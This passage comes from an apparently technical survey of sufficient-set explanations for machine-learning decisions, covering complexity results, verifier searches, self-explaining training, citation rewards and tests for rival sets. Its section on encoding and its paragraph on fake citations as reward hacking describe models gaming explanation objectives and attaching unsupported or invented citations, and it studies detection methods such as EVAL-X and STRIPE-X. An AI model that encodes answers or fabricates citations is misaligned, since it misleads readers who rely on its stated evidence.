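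Loosening δ doesn't help with decision trees. Subercaseaux and colleagues adapt a theorem by Kozachinskiy to show that an efficient algorithm may still return sets nearly d times as large as necessary, even if it can choose any probability within ε of the target. This result rests on a slightly different assumption, that no algorithm can solve logical satisfiability in close to polynomial time. The guarantees are even weaker when the replacement values come from a fixed dataset. Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method for neural networks or tree ensembles can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest size, even when the dataset contains a single example.

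These theorems rule out a general-purpose tool that is fast and always returns nearly the smallest set. They concern the worst case, so a tool may still do well on most decisions. It can also prove that a particular set is the smallest, as the hitting-set search did for B. A supplier that claims its explanations are minimal should therefore show the proof for each decision or say only that the search found nothing smaller.

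Bassan and colleagues show that some problems also become much easier if we ask which features settle decisions on average over everyone, rather than which settle one person's decision. In the loan model, we can measure this by the probability that two random applicants get the same decision if they give the same answers to certain questions. This probability is 0.625 with no questions, 0.75 with the question about income, and 0.89 with the question about defaults as well. Adding a question can never lower this average, although it can lower the probability for one person. Deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal set of questions, and it does so efficiently if the model runs in polynomial time and the average is over a fixed dataset. Such a set could help an auditor understand the lending policy, but it wouldn't tell B why the bank refused the loan.

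### Why linear models are easy

For a linear model with yes-or-no features, we can tell in advance which features belong in the set. Subercaseaux and colleagues give each feature the score

weight × (+1 for yes, −1 for no) × (+1 for approved, −1 for refused).

A positive score means the feature supports the decision. B's scores are 3 for the default, 2 for the missing savings, 1 each for the missing car and the second loan, and −5 for the steady income. The two features with the highest scores form {c, d}, one of B's minimum sets.

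Choosing the top-ranked features works for every size of set if each free feature is yes or no with equal probability. Suppose a set holds the missing car but leaves the savings free. Holding the savings and freeing the car instead can't lower the probability of refusal, because the savings have the larger weight and could change the total more. Repeating such swaps turns any set into the top-ranked set of the same size without lowering the probability. With 40 features, we therefore have 41 candidate sets, one for each size from 0 to 40, instead of 1.1 trillion.

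Subercaseaux and colleagues also prove that the probability never falls as we add features in ranked order. This allows a *binary search*, which tests the middle size, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. Six tests are enough for 40 features. If we want certainty (δ = 1), each test only has to add up the least favourable values. For δ below 1, calculating the exact probability is #P-hard, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling.

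Sampling can't settle a case in which the true probability is almost exactly δ. The algorithm avoids most such cases with a random choice at the start:

1. Pick a threshold δ\* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Rank the features by score.
3. Run a binary search over the sizes, estimating each probability from M random completions.
4. Return the smallest set whose estimate reaches δ\*.

With d features, the binary search tests about log d sizes. The number of samples M is large enough to bring each estimate within εγ / log d of the true probability, where γ is a small permitted chance of failure. A test can go wrong if δ\* falls within that distance of the true probability. This range is 2εγ / log d wide and δ\* comes from an interval of width 2ε, so the chance that δ\* falls in the range is at most γ / log d. Over about log d tests, the total chance is at most about γ. Sampling errors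 add a similar amount to the chance of failure, which a smaller γ can offset.

The running time is Õ(d / (ε²γ²)), where Õ leaves out logarithmic factors. It grows almost in proportion to the number of features, d, but small values of ε and γ require much more computation. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that 500 features with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 already take a lot of computation. Their formula gives more than a hundred million samples per test at those values.

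A weaker guarantee takes far less computation. With 500 features, about 380 samples per test give 99% confidence that the returned set has a probability of at least δ − 0.1 and that no smaller set reaches δ + 0.1. This follows from the ranking and Hoeffding's inequality. The returned set may not be a minimum one for any exact threshold, but many users would not need it to be.

The ranking argument fails if some answers are rarer than others. Suppose again that 10% of applicants have a second loan and 10% have a default, while half have savings. The missing savings score 2 and the second loan scores 1, but fixing the second loan gives a 0.66 probability of refusal, compared with 0.57 for fixing the missing savings. Most applicants have no second loan, so fixing that answer at "yes" raises the probability of refusal more than its weight suggests. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave such populations,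 as well as numerical features, to future work.

### Neural networks that add up separate features

A *neural additive model* keeps the sum of a linear model but replaces each weight with a small neural network that receives a single feature:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The model can learn, for example, that income matters a lot up to a certain level and hardly at all above it. No feature can change the effect of another, so we can rank the features by how far each could move the score towards the opposite decision. Holding the highest-ranked features fixed gives a minimum set, as in the linear case.

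If each feature can take only a few values, finding the largest push is easy. With 40 features divided into ten bands each, 400 evaluations of the small networks are enough. Bassan and colleagues prove that the smallest certain set can then be found in polynomial time for any additive model whose parts run in polynomial time, so they suggest dividing numerical inputs into bands. With continuous inputs and neural components, the problem becomes coNP-hard, though it remains below Σ₂ᵖ.

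In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to rank continuous features by how much each can lower the score. Suppose a feature's component returns 2 for the instance, and its lowest value over the permitted range is between −2 and 2. The verifier checks whether the component always stays at 0 or above. If so, the feature can lower the score by at most 2, and otherwise by between 2 and 4. The algorithm keeps halving these intervals, for all features in parallel, until they no longer overlap. This often took about three checks per feature. A binary search over the ranking then needs about five checks of the full model for 30 features.

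They tested this on tumour measurements and two credit datasets, with 20 to 30 features each. Every component had layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, or about 6,400 parameters, so the largest model had about 190,000. They compared it with the deletion algorithm, considering features either in a fixed order or from least to most sensitive. Each entry gives the average number of features and time in seconds over 50 instances.

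| Dataset | Minimum set | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| CREDIT | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

The minimum sets were much smaller than those found by deletion in most comparisons, but on FICO HELOC they took longer to find than either kind of deletion. On Breast Cancer, the average deletion time exceeded the stated limit of 600 seconds. Many of those runs had probably not finished, so their sets may have been large more because deletion was slow than because its final answers would have been poor.

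In the same paper, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier check with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The search then took five to seven seconds and returned smaller sets, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC. The samples had missed narrow dips in the components that were deep enough to change the decision. These sets might still suit a user who can accept rare exceptions, but they don't support a claim of certainty.

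### When features interact

Additive models can't represent a rule such as "a second loan matters only if there are no savings". *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add components for pairs or larger groups of features. It proves that finding the smallest sufficient set becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if each component is limited to a fixed number of features. In the worst case, these models are therefore as hard to explain as unrestricted neural networks.

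Taking the worst value of each component separately can fail to confirm that a set suffices, because a free feature may appear in several components, and the value that is worst for one may help in another. Refaeli and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features, of which only the second is free. One component returns −2 when that feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1. Another returns 3 when it is 0 and −2 when it is 1. Their sum is always 1, so the decision stays the same. But adding the worst value of each component gives −4, which can't confirm this.

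One of their solutions accepts this pessimism. They call a set *strongly sufficient* if the decision survives even when every component can choose its own values for the free features. This always implies ordinary sufficiency, and it lets a verifier study each component separately. An optimiser then looks for the fewest features to hold such that

sum of the components' worst losses ≤ distance of the score from the cut-off.

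The verifier gives each loss as a range, so the optimiser solves the problem once with the low ends and once with the high ends. If both answers have the same size, that size is the minimum. Otherwise, the verifier narrows the ranges and the optimiser solves the problem again.

Their other solution isn't pessimistic, but it works only if interactions are sparse. It merges components that share features, directly or through a chain of other components, until no two groups overlap. Each group then behaves like one component of an additive model, so the method finds a true minimum set. The computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, so the groups have to stay small.

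Refaeli and colleagues tested both solutions on nine datasets with pairwise interactions. These are some of the results for sparse models, with the same two deletion orders for comparison:

| Dataset (features) | % of features held: minimum / fixed order / least sensitive first | Seconds: minimum / fixed order / least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer (30) | 1.6 / 2.4 / 1.7 | 46 / 172 / 166 |
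| California Housing (8) | 15.7 / 16.9 / 15.8 | 50 / 10 / 10 |
| COMPAS, reoffending (13) | 19.7 / 31.5 / 23.7 | 40 / 1,334 / 168 |
| German Credit (20) | 31.3 / 66.3 / 54.8 | 216 / 3,064 / 1,620 |
| HELOC, home-equity credit (22) | 21.1 / 55.2 / 62.3 | 710 / 2,991 / 3,216 |

The sparse method had the smallest average set size on all nine datasets and was the fastest on seven. The strongly sufficient sets were smaller than those from both kinds of deletion on only four datasets, because the pessimistic rule makes sets larger. A model with 30 features has 465 components and about three million parameters when every pair of features is included.

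VeriX+, an existing method with better deletion, removes much of the new method's advantage in size. It tries to free whole blocks of features at once, so one successful check can replace many. On the Adult census data, its sets averaged 25.5% of the features, compared with 25.7% for the new method's strongly sufficient sets. But VeriX+ took a median of 332 seconds instead of 18, and it solved 7,562 of 9,769 cases, while the new method solved 9,665.

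The hitting-set search guarantees a minimum when it finishes, but it had more trouble finishing. It solved all 4,128 cases on California Housing, which has eight features, but only 72 of 154 on a diabetes dataset that also has eight, and 8 of 61 on a heart-disease dataset with 13.

Interactions also quickly increase computing time. On a bike-sharing dataset, finding a minimum set took under two seconds on average without interactions, 243 seconds with sparse pairs and 914 seconds with groups of three. With groups of four, fewer than a third of the cases had a usable explanation within an hour. Accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with groups of four. A lender would have to decide whether that gain justifies losing the proof for most applicants.

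For ordinary neural networks, the deletion algorithm still needs one full check per feature unless it can free several features at once. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks, so today's large language models are far beyond what they can handle.

### Small regions and large sets

The main objection to these proofs is that they hold only for the inputs the verifier considered. In the tests of interacting features, each numerical input could usually move by just a tenth of a standard deviation. If applicants' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, for instance, the guarantee covers a change of about 14 months. On Breast Cancer, the sets averaged about half a feature, so at least half of the tumours had an empty explanation. That is a correct result, but it shows only that small changes don't affect the decision. (The earlier tests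 on additive models left out trivial cases, which may be why their breast-cancer sets are larger.)

Widening the region makes the guarantee more useful but the explanation longer. When Refaeli and colleagues let the heart-disease inputs vary over their whole range in the training data, the average strongly sufficient set grew from about four of the 13 features (29.1%) to about eight (61.2%). Bassan and colleagues report that critics find absolute guarantees too strict, partly because the explanations are too long.

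One reply is to report how the size changes with the region, so that readers can see what the guarantee covers. For the neural additive models, the average sizes were:

| Permitted change in each normalised input | CREDIT | FICO HELOC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

These sets stay short even at the widest setting, partly because they are minimum sets. For one patient whom a model classified as free of heart disease, deletion returned a set of eight facts, while Refaeli and colleagues found a set of five: the type of chest pain, the resting heart trace, angina during exercise, the slope of one segment of the trace, and thalassemia status. They conclude that no set of four would suffice. However, their proof covers only strongly sufficient sets, so a smaller set that is sufficient in the ordinary sense could still exist.

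Another option is to accept a delta-sufficient set over the whole population, which is usually shorter but in theory harder to find. A bank that still wants certainty can instead exclude combinations of answers that no applicant could give. This leaves fewer possible counterexamples and often allows a shorter set.

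## Training a model to name its own sufficient inputs

Searching for a sufficient set can take minutes per decision, and verifiers can't yet handle the largest networks. The alternative is to train a model that returns a small set of features along with each prediction. Training takes longer, but each explanation then needs only one run of the model. But training favours whatever scores well, and a set can score well without being informative.

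### A selector and a predictor

The rationale model that Lei and colleagues built in 2016 consists of two neural networks. The *selector* reads a whole review and marks the words to keep. The *predictor* receives only those words and predicts the rating. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and omitted words).

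The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards brevity, and the third favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. The predictor receives only the extract from the review, so the extract is always sufficient for the predictor's rating.

Two later methods, L2X from 2018 and INVASE from 2019, extend this design to other kinds of input. They can also explain an existing model if its predictions serve as the labels. L2X fixes the number of features in advance, while INVASE charges a penalty λ for each feature, so the size can vary between inputs. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the shared objective roughly as maximising the average of

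log P(label | kept features) − λ × (number of kept features).

### When the choice of features gives away the answer

Suppose we train a selector and a predictor on the loan model's decisions. The selector reads all five answers, so it can work out the decision by itself. It could then keep only the answer about the car for every approval, and only the answer about the second loan for every refusal. The predictor could learn which question goes with which decision, so it would get the decisions for applicants A and B right even though they gave the same answers to both questions. The explanation for A's approval would be "no car", a fact that counted against A.

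Jethani and colleagues call this *encoding* the prediction and prove that the objective favours it. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. When they trained L2X to keep a single pixel of each handwritten digit, its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly because the pixel's position encoded the digit.

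They also prove that the objective leaves out features that only determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. For a patient with chest pain, the best guide to the risk of death may be a heart scan if troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can keep the relevant image and omit the troponin result, because the choice of image already reveals whether troponin was abnormal.

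To detect encoding, they train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on inputs with a random half of the features masked. Random masks contain no code, so EVAL-X can learn only from the values it receives. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains its own predictor in the same way and then trains the selector to find features that work for that predictor. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation but trains the two networks together. These are the accuracies on the digits:

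| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Once the code is removed, the single pixels L2X selects predict the digit little better than a guess among ten. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that separate training accounts for most of the improvement. On synthetic data with a feature like troponin, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the other methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. But REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE, 10.7% against 1.3% on one dataset.

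Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. The rankings are useful evidence of what the regions contain, but a region can help a radiologist even if the model didn't use it.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of encoding. An explanation encodes the label if, among inputs that share the displayed values, knowing that the selector chose those features changes the probability of the label. In the population we used earlier, the loan model approves 43% of applicants without a car but all of those whose explanation is "no car", a difference that comes entirely from the selector's choice.

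Puli and colleagues also show that EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one when the size is limited. Take three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label matches a with 90% probability, and otherwise it matches b with 90% probability. An explanation that always shows the coin the label is likely to match hides c, which determines which coin that is. EVAL-X doesn't account for why that coin was shown, so it gives the label a (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 70% chance of matching it. The label matches it 90% of the time, so the explanation scores well. An explanation that always shows c encodes nothing, but c alone gives each label a 50% chance, so EVAL-X ranks this explanation lower. Puli and colleagues propose another score, STRIPE-X, which measures the extra information in the choice of which inputs to show, and they prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above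 every encoding one. They used it to find encoding in explanations that a language model produced for the sentiment of film reviews.

EVAL-X can also give a high score to words that indicate the label but were chosen without testing how the model uses them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that looks up a model's prediction for a film review and picks words statistically associated with that label. With ten such words per review, EVAL-X still reached 83.7% accuracy. An independent predictor can therefore show that the words are informative, but testing whether they are sufficient for the original model's decision requires running that model.

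### Sufficient subset training

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues train a single network to do both jobs. Each training step of their method, *sufficient subset training*, works like this:

1. Run the network on the instance. It returns a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature.
2. Keep the features that score at least 0.5 and replace the others.
3. Run the network again on the mixed input.
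4. Adjust the network to reduce the combined loss below.

prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × (sum of the feature scores)

The prediction loss is −log of the probability that the first run gives to the correct class. The faithfulness loss is −log of the probability that the second run gives to the class *predicted* in the first. The faithfulness loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 0.69 when it is 0.5. Its target is the model's own prediction, so the method can also produce sufficient sets for the model's mistakes.

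The weight ξ controls brevity. Bassan and colleagues fixed λ at 1 and tried values of ξ from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻¹¹ for images. Larger values gave smaller but less faithful sets. As ξ approached zero, the sets settled at about half the features. They attribute this to the 0.5 cut-off, which selects a random half of the features at the start of training, and to training then doing little to change that selection.

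The omitted features can be set to fixed values, drawn at random or allowed to take any nearby value. For nearby values, *robust masking* searches for a combination that changes the predicted class. It adjusts the omitted features in ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the prediction loss. For images, each pixel value could change by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search can miss a combination that changes the class, so finding none is weaker evidence than a verifier's proof.

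### Results on images and text

For images, Bassan and colleagues compared robust masking with Anchors and with Carter and colleagues' backward removal. Each entry gives the share of the input kept, the share of sets that survived the attack, and the time per explanation.

| Images | Anchors | Backward removal | Sufficient subset training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 9.0% / 97.5% / 0.11 s | 2.4% / 98.1% / 4.3 s | 1.4% / 99.3% / 0.000001 s |
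| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 20.9% / 86.5% / 0.8 s | 0.9% / 84.6% / 195 s | 13.0% / 90.4% / 0.00001 s |
| ImageNet | 20.3% / 88.9% / 119 s | 0.2% / 77.3% / 262 s | 0.5% / 80.9% / 0.0001 s |

A model trained this way produces each explanation far faster. The improvements in set size and faithfulness are less consistent, since backward removal found smaller sets on both photograph collections and Anchors was more faithful on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 0.15 points on MNIST compared with ordinary training, but fell by 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

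The other methods explained ordinary networks, while the trained network produced its own explanations. It was also trained to resist the attack, so part of its faithfulness may come from a more stable network rather than better sets. In another test on ImageNet, Bassan and colleagues drew the free pixels at random within the same 0.12 limit. The sets contained only 0.07% of the pixels, yet 80% of the sets were sufficient. With so few pixels fixed, the prediction would probably have stayed the same under most of these changes anyway. They don't report how often it stays the same with no pixels fixed, which would settle the question. When they let CIFAR-10's free pixels take any value, the sets grew to 51% of the image and only 16% of the sets were sufficient.

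On text, the trained sets were usually more reliable but longer. The tasks were judging film reviews (IMDB) and deciding how two sentences are logically related (SNLI).

| Task and replacement | Method | Input kept | Sets still sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, mask symbol | backward removal | 22.6% | 97.9% |
| | sufficient subset training | 29.0% | 98.1% |
| IMDB, random words | Anchors | 1.1% | 89.1% |
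| | sufficient subset training | 49.7% | 95.7% |
| SNLI, mask symbol | backward removal | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| | sufficient subset training | 39.0% | 95.9% |
| SNLI, random words | Anchors | 10.0% | 35.2% |
| | sufficient subset training | 53.7% | 95.4% |

Accuracy fell by less than one point in all four settings. The longer sets improve faithfulness greatly for SNLI, but for film reviews with random replacements the gain is under seven points, and the reader gets half the review instead of a few words. A reader who can accept some exceptions would probably prefer the shorter set.

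Encoding is possible here too, because the same network chooses the features in the first run and reads the mixed input in the second. Mask symbols reveal which features it chose, so it could learn to recognise a pattern of masks instead of using the words. Bassan and colleagues took networks trained with mask symbols and tested them with random replacement words instead. The share of sufficient sets dropped from 95.9% to 44.8% on SNLI and from 98.1% to 75.7% on IMDB. We would expect this drop if the mask pattern had carried some of the answer, but random words may also be more disruptive than masks. An evaluation with STRIPE-X could help separate these two possibilities.

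### Predicting the next step in a business process

In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) apply the method to records of how companies handle loan applications and support requests. The network reads the events in a case so far and predicts the next one. They compare its explanations with those Anchors produces for an ordinary network, allowing Anchors up to ten minutes per prediction.

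| Event log | Accuracy, ordinary / self-explaining | Sufficient explanations, Anchors / self-explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Software help desk | 66.9% / 79.9% | 15.7% / 41.4% |
| Dutch loan applications | 77.9% / 77.1% | 4.2% / 63.5% |
| Volvo IT incidents | 69.2% / 70.9% | 2.2% / 48.0% |
| Dutch loan offers | 75.5% / 71.8% | 8.8% / 67.4% |

The self-explaining network took at most about 0.005 seconds per explanation. Anchors scored low partly because of the time limit. On the Volvo records, it finished only 4% of its explanations in time, but 52% of those were sufficient.

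The self-explaining network also failed to give a sufficient set for a third to more than half of the predictions, apparently because it selected too few values. Every explanation automatically includes the position number of each event, and the Volvo records have space for 123 events. The average Volvo explanation had 125 values, so the network itself had selected only about two. For the help desk, it had selected about one. When Bassan and colleagues limited the search to lower brevity weights, the help-desk selection grew to about eight values and the share of sufficient sets rose from 41% to 74%, but accuracy fell from 79.9% to 73.0%.

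### Teaching language models to cite what they used

A citation in a chatbot's answer resembles a sufficient set if the cited text alone would lead the model to write the same statement. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use this as a training signal. Their model answers questions about a long document and cites numbered sentences after each statement. They score a citation by adding two quantities:

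hold = log P(statement | cited sentences) − log P(statement | whole document)

drop = log P(statement | whole document) − log P(statement | document without the cited sentences)

The hold is high when the cited sentences are sufficient, and the drop is high when they are necessary. The probability given the whole document cancels out, which leaves

reward = log P(statement | cited sentences) − log P(statement | document without them).

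Suppose the statement has a probability of 0.5 with only the cited sentence and 0.05 with only the rest of the document. The reward is log(0.5 / 0.05), or about 2.3. If another sentence repeats the same fact, the probability might still be 0.5 without the cited sentence. The reward would then be zero, even though the cited sentence is still sufficient. Citing both sentences restores the reward. The method therefore favours citing every source of a repeated fact, which may suit a reader checking the evidence but doesn't give the smallest sufficient set.

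Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that already produced citations. They had the model sample ten candidate citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model on about 2,000 answers to prefer these highest-reward citations over its original ones.

GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement and whether every citation was relevant. F1, which combines the two measures, rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with sampling, to 77.9 with training and to 79.1 with both. Training hardly changed answer accuracy, which went from 69.6 to 69.8.

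The citations that won on reward also tended to be slightly longer, so a model trained directly on them learned to cite more text. On one dataset, its F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues then added random nearby sentences to the shorter, losing citations so that length no longer distinguished winning from losing citations, and F1 rose to 71.5. With 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, however, citations again became much longer and F1 fell to 64.4.

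GPT-4o judges whether the cited text supports a statement, while the reward measures whether the model depends on that text. But the reward can miss a statement's dependence on the document, because the question and the earlier parts of the answer remain in the input when it is computed.

Other training methods reward citations that appear to support a claim, but don't test whether the model used the source to write it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that training on people's preferences can encourage invented references, because these look as convincing as real ones to anyone who doesn't check. *DR Tulu* (2025) rewards research reports partly for the share of their citations that point to a stored source. A language model also judges whether the cited snippets support each claim fully, partially or not at all. This discourages invented references, but a model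 could still write a claim from memory and attach a supporting source afterwards. SelfCite's removal test would give that citation a low reward, since the claim would remain probable without the source.

*REFACT* (2026) rewards reasoning whose cited facts are enough to answer the question, which is close to the sufficiency half of SelfCite. Adding this reward gave the best average results for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains models that retrieve visual and written material. Citation precision improved slightly and then levelled off when training did not include a citation reward. Adding the reward improved performance further, including on kinds of data absent from training.

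### When training is worth its cost

The extra training time can be large. On ImageNet, Bassan and colleagues' ordinary training took about 21 hours, and sufficient subset training with robust masking took 80. Backward removal took 262 seconds per image, so the additional 59 hours would be recovered after about 810 explanations. If the developer had to train with all seven brevity weights to find a good one, recovering the time would take about 7,400 explanations. On CIFAR-10, Anchors took only 0.8 seconds per image, so recovering the extra time for a single training run would take about 3,400.

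Training therefore suits a service that must explain many decisions immediately and can accept a small loss of accuracy. It makes little sense for a loan application with 40 entries, where a backward pass is already quick. Retraining also can't explain a decision an older model has already made.

A service can also combine the two approaches by testing each set the network produces and searching only when the set fails. On ImageNet, about a fifth of the sets failed the attack. If a search took as long as it did for the ordinary network, the average would be about 50 seconds per image instead of 262. For citations, a developer can skip training if the model provides the probabilities of its statements, because sampling ten candidates and keeping the best produced 3.7 points of SelfCite's 5.3-point gain.

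## Checking a small set for rivals and artefacts

A set can be provably sufficient and still mislead the person who reads it. A letter that cites only applicant B's missing car, missing savings and second loan gives a sufficient set, but it leaves out the recent default, which cost B the most points. Four further checks catch problems that a test of sufficiency misses:

1. Look for rival sets, because the one we found may omit a fact that matters to the reader.
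2. Remove the set from the input, because the decision may stand without it.
3. Ask whether the set makes sense, because it may work only on the strange inputs that masking creates.
4. Repeat the search with small changes, because the result may be an accident of the settings.

### Looking for rival sets

Once we have all four of B's sets, we can count how often each fact appears. The default is in three of them. The missing car, the missing savings and the second loan are in two each, and the steady income is in none. No single change would get B the loan, because no fact is in all four sets.

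Some searches can't find rivals like B's. The sufficient-input-subsets method of Carter and colleagues returns only sets with no features in common, but any two of B's sets share a fact. Camburu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a toy model that scores a beer's taste. In "Tastes good, refreshing", "Tastes" and either adjective are together enough for the score. Once the search has used "Tastes" in one set, it can't find the other.

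Asking for small sets doesn't solve this either. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a model to propose sets, which a separate program accepts or rejects. If every accepted set earns the same reward, the proposals contain unnecessary features. If larger sets earn less, the model keeps proposing the smallest set. They therefore judge a group of proposals together. Under the strict definition, an accepted set certifies every larger set that contains it. Each proposal earns credit only for the sets that no other proposal certifies.

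Suppose the proposals for B are {c, d}, {b, c, d} and {b, d, e}. By simple counting, {c, d} gets credit for four sets, {b, d, e} for two and {b, c, d} for none, because {c, d} already certifies {b, c, d} and every set that contains it. On logic problems with known answers, this method found most of the minimal sets, while methods that judged each proposal separately found at most a quarter.

Importance scores don't replace a list of rivals, because they measure average contributions instead of what is enough for this one prediction. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If half of all applicants have each feature, B's values are:

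| Fact about B | Shapley value, in points | Sets that include it |
|---|---|---|
| steady income | +2.5 | 0 of 4 |
| recent default | −1.5 | 3 of 4 |
| no savings | −1 | 2 of 4 |
| no car | −0.5 | 2 of 4 |
| second open loan | −0.5 | 2 of 4 |

The values add up to −1, the difference between B's total of 1 and the average total of 2. Income has the largest value but isn't in any set, because it counts towards approval.

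A sufficient set can also omit evidence that the model used. Another of Camburu and colleagues' toy models adds up scores for different aspects of a beer. It gives a review 1 point for an "amazing appearance", 0.6 for a "good smell" and −0.6 for a "bad taste", for a total of 1. The minimal sufficient set is "amazing" and "appearance", because the other two scores cancel out. The Shapley values include both judgements, at 0.40 for "good" and −0.23 for "bad", but don't show that their scores cancel exactly.

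### Showing several sets at once

Shitole and colleagues display rival sets for a photograph in a *structured attention graph*. The top level shows three minimal sufficient sets of image patches, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each level below removes one more patch from these sets and shows the network's confidence in each resulting version. A branch stops when the confidence falls below 40%. A large drop in confidence between levels means that the removed patch matters when the rest of the set is present.

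Their widest search found an average of 1.87 sets per image when the sets could share no patches, and 4.51 when any two could share one. But in their breakdown by image, 79% of images have exactly one set when no overlap is allowed, which implies an average nearer 1.2. The averages may therefore overstate how common rivals are.

To test the display, Shitole and colleagues gave 60 engineering students either the graph or one of two kinds of heatmap, and asked them which of two partly covered photographs the network would classify with more confidence. Those with the graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, while the heatmap groups got 5.4 and 5.3, hardly better than guessing. Another 40 students used the graph either without interactive highlighting or with only the top row of sets, and both groups did significantly worse than those with the full graph. Seeing what happens when a patch disappears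 therefore seems to help more than seeing the rival sets alone. But the questions were about covering parts of an image, which is what the graph shows, so the benefit may be smaller for other tasks. Reading the graph also took longer.

### A bank that cites only finances

Choosing one explanation over another can also hide something. In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi imagine a bank that lends only to applicants who are white or wealthy, in a place where race is a protected attribute. The bank refuses a poor black woman and tells her the reason was her finances. Watson and Floridi accept this explanation as accurate and simple but call it disingenuous, because citing her race would be just as accurate and would matter far more to her and to regulators. They call this problem *counterfactual eclipse*.

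The bank's answer is accurate as a counterfactual, since she would have got the loan if she had been wealthy. But her finances alone aren't a sufficient set, because a white applicant with the same finances would have got the loan. Her only sufficient set contains both her finances and her race, so a bank that had to give a sufficient set would have to mention race.

This protection depends on the strict definition. If 96% of applicants are not white, finances alone are 0.96-sufficient for a refusal. It also depends on the lending rule. If the bank required applicants to be both white and wealthy, failing either condition would be sufficient for a refusal, and the bank could validly prove that an applicant's finances alone were sufficient. An auditor who suspects that a feature has a hidden influence can have the deletion algorithm try to free it last, which makes it more likely to remain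 in the set.

### Removing the set

A necessity test keeps every input except those in the set and checks whether the decision changes. The table shows this test for B, with each free feature equally likely to be yes or no.

| Facts about B | Probability of refusal with only these held | Probability of refusal with everything else held |
|---|---|---|
| {c} | 15/16 | 1 |
| {c, d} | 1 | 3/4 |
| {b, c} | 1 | 3/4 |
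| {c, e} | 1 | 3/4 |
| {b, d, e} | 1 | 7/8 |

The default alone is almost sufficient, but the model would still refuse B without it. Removing {b, d, e} lowers the probability of refusal less than removing any of the pairs, because the default stays in place, and this is a good reason to prefer one of the pairs. For A, removing {a, c, d} lowers the probability of approval from 1 to 1/8, so that set is far more necessary than any of B's.

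DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turn these two tests into scores for rationales. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets, including film reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. For a model's own rationale,

sufficiency = P(class | whole text) − P(class | rationale only)

comprehensiveness = P(class | whole text) − P(class | text without the rationale).

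The sufficiency score measures how much confidence the model loses when only the rationale remains, so lower is better, unlike with the comprehensiveness score.

Suppose a film review contains the words "superb" and "gripping", and a model is 95% confident that the review is positive. It is 93% confident given only "superb" and 91% confident without that word. The sufficiency score is 0.02, which is good, but the comprehensiveness score is only 0.04, as we would expect if "gripping" were a rival. Removing both words would test that. If confidence still hardly changed, either the review contains other praise or the model would classify almost any review as positive.

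ERASER also measures how well the model's rationales match those that people marked. DeYoung and colleagues keep this separate from the two scores above, because a passage can look convincing to people without having influenced the model. They present the scores as a starting point and consider how best to measure faithfulness an open question.

Checking whether a set is necessary to the decision works better as a test of that set than as the only goal of a search. Carter and colleagues warn that searching for a small set whose removal changes the decision can produce "adversarial artifacts", which exploit quirks of the model and are hard to interpret.

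### Looking for sets that pass both tests

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* combines the two goals in one search. For a set S of limited size, it minimises

α × (gap between the average output with S held and the original output) + (1 − α) × (gap between the average output with S removed and the average output with nothing held).

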